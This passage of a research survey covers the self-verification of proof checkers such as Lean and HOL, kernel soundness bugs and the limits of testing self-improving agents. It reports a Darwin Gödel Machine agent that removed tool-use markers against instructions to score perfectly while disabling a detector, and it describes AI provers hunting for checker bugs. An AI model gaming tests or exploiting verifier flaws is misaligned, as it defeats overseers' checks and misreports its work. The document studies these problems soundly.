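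In the TYPES 2025 version of the paper, Carneiro reports proofs that parts of the type checker are correct. The largest gap in the theory concerns inductive types, which describe data built in steps, such as numbers, lists and trees. Lean4Lean checks definitions of these types, but Carneiro had not yet stated exactly what a valid definition adds to the logic. Nobody had formalised a full proof of Lean's soundness by January 2026, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, 2026).

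### Checkers that approve a new version

Milawa, which Jared Davis described in a 2009 thesis, can replace its whole proof checker. According to *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), it accepts a new checker only with a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one can. Löb's theorem does not block this proof, because the proof compares two checkers and does not have to establish that their theorems are true. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove anything new. If the original logic is inconsistent, every later version may be too. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa is sound down to its machine code.

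Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a way to conclude that a statement is true because a checker has proved it. They worked in HOL4 with a formalised copy of HOL, which they call inner HOL. Their method has three steps:

1. Assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that one cannot reach it from smaller sets by taking all subsets or by joining together fewer sets. Use it to build a universe of sets in which everything inner HOL proves is true.
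2. Given a statement, run a program that constructs a proof that the inner copy of the statement means the same as the original.
3. Conclude that if inner HOL proves the copy, the original is true.

The second step took about 1,800 lines of code, because the inner copy of every symbol must have the right meaning. The resulting reflection principle works even for a false statement, where it shows that inner HOL cannot prove it.

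The inner proof cannot assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists. To trust inner proofs that assume n such cardinals, one above another, Fallenstein and Kumar have to assume n + 1. They apply this to an operating system that can install new versions of itself. Each new version needs a proof that, for every number t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, the system will stay safe for t more updates. Trusting that proof uses up one cardinal and installing the version uses up one update, so the new version can apply the same rule to the next one. Guaranteeing safety for any number of updates requires assuming that, for every t, there are t inaccessible cardinals.

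### How much stronger the outer logic has to be

Each of these results uses a logic that goes beyond the one it is about.

| Logic shown to be sound, consistent or normalising | Logic that the proof uses |
|---|---|
| HOL without infinity | HOL |
| HOL | HOL with Harrison's axiom about large sets |
| HOL with n inaccessible cardinals | HOL with n + 1 inaccessible cardinals |
| Rocq with n universes | Rocq with n + k universes, where k is at most 4 |
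| Lean 3 | ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every n |

A universe in Rocq is a type whose members are types. Rocq has an endless series of universes, because a single type of all types would lead to a contradiction. The figure of at most four extra universes comes from Gross, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *A Performant Prototype Rewriting Primitive for Coq*, who describe it as folklore. They suggest that a verified tool could choose the number of universes separately for each task, so that it could handle any number of universes. Like Artemov's selector proofs, this would cover every case without proving one general statement about all of them.

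These extra assumptions are modest by the standards of set theory. A mathematician who accepts ZFC gets a real consistency proof for HOL. But someone who doubts HOL has even more reason to doubt HOL with an extra axiom.

### Soundness bugs in kernels

Most known soundness bugs are in the checker's code. *A proof of false in Coq* exploits a mistake in a fast method of computation, which went wrong for types with more than 255 basic forms. Lean 3 never had a reported soundness bug in its kernel, but some appeared in Lean 4 after its developers extended the kernel to make it faster. Carneiro found one while working to verify Lean4Lean, and it has since been fixed.

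In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two more soundness bugs within a week. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had simpler ways to cheat.

The second bug attracted more attention. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, who had worked on both HOL projects, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

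*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian excerpts the developers' account, traces the bug to how the kernel handled inductive types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these types into simpler ones before checking them. The translation dropped any parameter that the data never used, so the kernel never checked it. A badly formed expression in that parameter could make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction.

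The disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the missing parameter, but an unrelated bug made the old version accept an expression there that it should have rejected. The developers concluded that independent checkers are still useful, since getting the disproof past both took two separate bugs, but that people must keep them up to date.

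Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types. He had seen an advantage in following the C++ code closely, since a proof about Lean4Lean would then also be evidence about the official kernel. But this meant that Lean4Lean couldn't catch mistakes it shared with the kernel. The bug, a missing check, was in the area where the verification had its largest gap. Completing a correctness proof there would have required showing that the checker accepts only well-formed parameters, which was impossible without the missing check.

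Other errors lie outside the kernel, so even a perfect proof about the kernel would not rule them out. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a bug in the code that runs Lean programs. A request to read an enormous number of bytes made a calculation overflow, so the program set aside only 23 bytes of memory. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, showed that Lean would accept a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem because of a flaw in a function that cuts up text. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

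### Kernels and proofs written by AI

In a 2006 talk, Harrison described a "robust view" that such bugs do happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. This view was reasonable when people wrote the proofs, because someone trying to prove a theorem would have to run into the bug by accident and not notice anything odd. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find the bug and use it.

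AI systems can also write proofs faster than people can read them. Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a large Rocq proof with no help beyond the prompt. If nobody reads the proofs, the kernel is the only safeguard against a false step.

After the Collatz bug, Lean's release notes promised more testing and more independent kernels, and advised anyone checking possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticised the amount of code in Lean's kernel. Handling complicated inductive types outside the kernel, as Lean 3 did, leaves less code to trust, but Carneiro notes that the older method was slow and did not cover every definition.

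Lean's developers also run a public collection of tests for new kernels. One of them, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, targets a meaningless self-check. When a file defines an inductive type, it also lists rules for computing with that type. A checker should work out the rules itself and compare them with the list. A faulty checker might compare the list with itself, which always succeeds, and accept rules that lead to a contradiction.

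### Errors in the program and errors in the logic

Self-verification can catch errors in a program because it checks the code against the logic's rules, which don't depend on the code. If the code breaks a rule, an honest attempt to prove it correct gets stuck at that point. The objection that an inconsistent theory proves everything matters little here, as long as the logic is consistent and the proof doesn't exploit the bug it is meant to exclude.

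AI makes that last condition harder to assume. Harrison thought an unknown bug was unlikely to turn up in the proof that the kernel is correct, but he was not considering a prover that looks for bugs. If an AI system proves a kernel correct and only that kernel checks the proof, the proof is weak evidence of the kernel's correctness. Exporting the proof to a checker with a different design, as Harrison suggested, matters more now than it did in 2006.

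A self-check cannot rule out errors in the logic itself. If HOL were inconsistent, Harrison's proof about HOL without infinity would still go through, and so would a proof of any other statement. The best evidence that these logics are consistent comes mainly from interpreting them in set theory and from long use without a contradiction. A contradiction in ZFC would undermine that evidence, however carefully people had verified the kernels. A proof from weaker assumptions that Rocq is normalising would strengthen the evidence, though by Gödel's theorem those assumptions cannot all be provable in Rocq.

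A soundness bug in code that someone had already proved correct would be strong evidence against self-verification as a way to catch errors in the program, but none of the bugs described here is of that kind. Lean4Lean offers a direct test. If Carneiro or others complete its theory of inductive types, the proof should fail for the code as it stood before July 2026 and succeed for the corrected version.

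## Does a self-improving agent need a proof that it can be trusted?

Milawa replaces its proof checker only when it has a proof that the old checker could prove everything the new one can. A self-improving agent that needed the same assurance about every change to its code would need proofs about how well it will act, which are much harder to find. Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent that would work this way in *Gödel Machines*. Nobody has built a practical one, but other agents have improved themselves by testing their changes instead of proving that they would help.

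### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, information about its environment, and its goal, such as maximizing expected total reward over its lifetime. The axioms can include the machine's own code without an infinite regress, since a program can print itself.

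The machine changes itself in three steps:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program, which may rewrite any of the machine's software, including the searcher.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate at a stated time gives higher expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
3. If it finds one before that time, the machine runs the candidate.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route, but it can easily prove that leaving now is better than planning further.

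An agent that keeps its present code can still make any better change that the searcher finds later. A proof that the candidate is better therefore also shows that waiting for another candidate is worse. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle the comparison and the axioms describe the world correctly. In general, the axioms have to be sound, because a consistent theory such as Solovay's can prove false statements.

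A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber did not find this worrying, because he thought people could not do much either when no proof exists. Fallenstein and Soares found two more specific problems, including the Löbian obstacle, which lets the machine approve only successors with weaker axioms.

The other problem arises when the machine compares changing itself with staying as it is. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and its next "proof" might happen to lead it to the best possible action. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a change is strictly better than no change.

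This argument doesn't cover every case. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever but is still in a set-up phase that earns nothing. Any delay loses reward, so starting to press the lever now is the best option, and even a lucky inconsistent machine could not do better.

### Tests in place of proofs

Testing changes is an older idea than proving them useful. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb in the early 1980s, but it relied on its user to discard the bad ones, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In the 1990s, Schmidhuber used an algorithm that undid any change that had not led to faster rewards.

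Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to agents that write software. They argued that proving most changes useful is impossible in practice. For example, whether a new testing tool helps an agent depends on how the language model behind the agent was trained. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it does the following:

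1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and keeps it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original agent code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

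The system improved more when the agents making the changes were also improving, and when it kept old versions. Performance fell twice among the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors, and improved after each drop. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded the weaker versions.

The agents could read and change all their own code, but not the language model or the program that chose which agents to keep. The DGM is therefore evidence that an agent can improve a large part of itself without a proof, as long as something outside it runs the tests.

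Agents can cheat on those tests. In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never used. The agents' code added special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and the test detected invented results by looking for those markers in the model's own text. After only two changes in its line of descent, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against instructions, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. This happened even though the checking code was hidden from the agents, and such cheating was more common when they could see it.

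*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also let agents edit the procedure for proposing changes, which the DGM had kept fixed. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, had this feature too, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. The new agents improved at tasks other than programming. Their accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%, although the first agent scored 0% only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A DGM adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and the difference between the two systems' scores was not statistically significant.

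The stronger evidence is that the ability to make improvements carried over to a new task. Agents that had learned to make changes while working on paper review and robotics could then produce better graders of olympiad mathematics, a task on which the original agent had made little or no progress in 50 rounds. They had invented ways to remember past attempts and track performance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or accelerating improvement, and in their main experiments the tests and the method of choosing parent agents were still fixed.

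Other projects have changed how the system judges agents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do, and that the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators along with the agents.

### A gate that must accept or reject

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic test could correctly judge every change to an agent. They treat agents as programs. Under their simplest scoring rule, an agent scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a program that takes the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and accepts or rejects q. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

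No gate is both. Let p be an agent that outputs 0, so its score is 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that obtains its own code, runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate has missed an improvement.

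Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but the proof also constructs a candidate that defeats the gate. They use the same idea against a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. This gate can even read the program that generates the list. Suppose the list consists of one new candidate followed by endless copies of p. The candidate runs the gate and outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not, so the gate is wrong either way.

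Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If such a gate always halted and were wrong about each pair of agents at most a third of the time, a program without randomness could work through every possible series of tosses and take the more likely answer. That program would be right about every pair, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes a bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

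The theorem doesn't cover a gate that relies on a person's judgement, because Moser and colleagues don't treat a person as a computable procedure. This doesn't show that people would do better. If a program could simulate the person's judgement, a candidate could contain that program and the same argument would apply.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

A gate can be both sound and complete if it measures something more limited. Suppose an agent scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate up to the step limit and pick one that scores higher than the current agent. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than any candidate is allowed. It runs out of time and scores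 0.

The guarantee now covers only the measured score, which counts only the tasks that an agent solves within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every change raises the measured score and lowers the true score. The table shows their construction for six tasks.

| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
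| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. No agent is trying to fool the gate, and the gate measures its own score perfectly. Retesting with a longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing this occasionally. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agents adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

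The agent that removed its markers exploited a different weakness. Its test didn't measure the intended property at all, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

### How this differs from the Löbian obstacle

An outside judge with a stronger theory than the agent's can avoid the Löbian obstacle. But the gate theorem applies to outside judges too, so no automatic judge can be right about every proposed change, however strong its theory.

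The gate theorem is also less restrictive, because it rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate can still be sound if it rejects every change or, more usefully, if it accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement in a sound theory, as a Gödel machine does.

Such a gate always misses infinitely many improvements. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every change the gate would accept. But no program can list every improvement. An agent that never halts scores 0, so replacing it with one that outputs 1 is an improvement, and no general method can confirm that an agent never halts. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, we could add them to the first list and get a complete list, which is impossible.

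With this simple score, the only improvements a reasonably strong proof-based gate misses are replacements for agents that never halt, and few people would mind losing those. The Löbian obstacle points to more important missed improvements, which are successors that reason as well as the agent does and act on proofs it has not seen. An agent that relies on tests can accept such successors, but it has no guarantee about how they will behave outside the tests.

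### Does lasting improvement need full introspection?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different requirement. They conjecture that a system can keep improving on its own only if it has introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate its own program from a complete internal description. They draw an analogy to von Neumann's view that a machine must exceed a certain level of complexity to build machines at least as complex as itself.

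A narrower result has been proved. Suppose a finite system gets no copy of its code from outside, and can work out and carry out any edit to any part of that code. Then it must contain a description of its whole working part and a mechanism for reading that description, which is the structure of a quine. The theorem covers only systems that can make every possible edit, and an agent could improve for a long time without that ability.

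The DGM does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its agents read their code from files, which a quine may not do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would reply that such a system still depends on outside support and so doesn't improve on its own. That is true of the DGM, but the reply makes the conjecture partly a matter of definition and doesn't explain why reading a file should stop an agent from improving.

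A companion theorem states that a program with full introspection can reach every possible program through a series of changes to itself. The proof allows any rule for making changes, but a program whose own rule leaves its code unchanged will never become anything else. The theorem therefore describes what this design permits, not what a particular program will do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang warn, based on the theorem, that no safety rule in a program's code is guaranteed to survive. The design alone doesn't protect such a rule, but a particular program might never change it.

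They also show that adding a proof requirement to their design makes it equivalent to a Gödel machine. The resulting system would have a complete description of itself, but, like a Gödel machine, it would have difficulty proving its successors trustworthy.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that current language models have only partial introspection. The models know something about what they can and cannot do, but they predict their own behavior poorly and don't reliably find their own errors. The evidence on self-prediction is mixed. In one 2025 study, models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on examples of it, but another study tested 21 models and found no sign that they had special access to their own knowledge of language. Models also cannot read their own weights, the numbers that determine how they work, and there would be far too many to fit in the text a model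 can process at once.

This is good evidence that current models lack a complete description of themselves, but weaker evidence that this lack holds them back. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that self-modification in current models stops helping after a few rounds, but the DGM was still finding better agents well beyond that. They also describe their view of current models as an architectural assessment that does not follow from the recursion theorem alone.

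### What would settle the question

Agents whose mistakes people can detect and reverse have already made some improvements to themselves without a proof. We don't yet know whether tests are enough over thousands of changes. To find out, researchers could run a system like the DGM for that long and regularly measure it on new tasks, with longer time limits and tests that the agents never saw. If those results kept rising with the ordinary scores, the case for requiring proofs would be much weaker. If they fell while the ordinary scores rose, the usual tests would not be enough.

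Testing the introspection conjecture requires comparing agents that differ only in how much of themselves they can read and change. One group could have access to its code, and another to its code and its language model's weights, with equal computing power and the same outside tests. If only the second group kept improving, that would support the conjecture. An agent that kept improving without a complete self-description or outside help would refute it.

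Agents that can rewrite their own tests are a harder case because we cannot judge their progress by the scores they give themselves. A comparison would need a separate test that they cannot change.

Good test results cannot rule out a rare failure, and for some agents, such as one that controls a dam without supervision, the first serious mistake could be irreversible. Such an agent would need a proof of at least the property that matters, such as a limit on how many gates a successor opens at once. The Löbian obstacle would remain serious if these limited proofs were too weak to justify approving useful successors. It would matter much less if someone built an agent that could approve a long series of more capable successors while proving only the properties that keep the dam safe.
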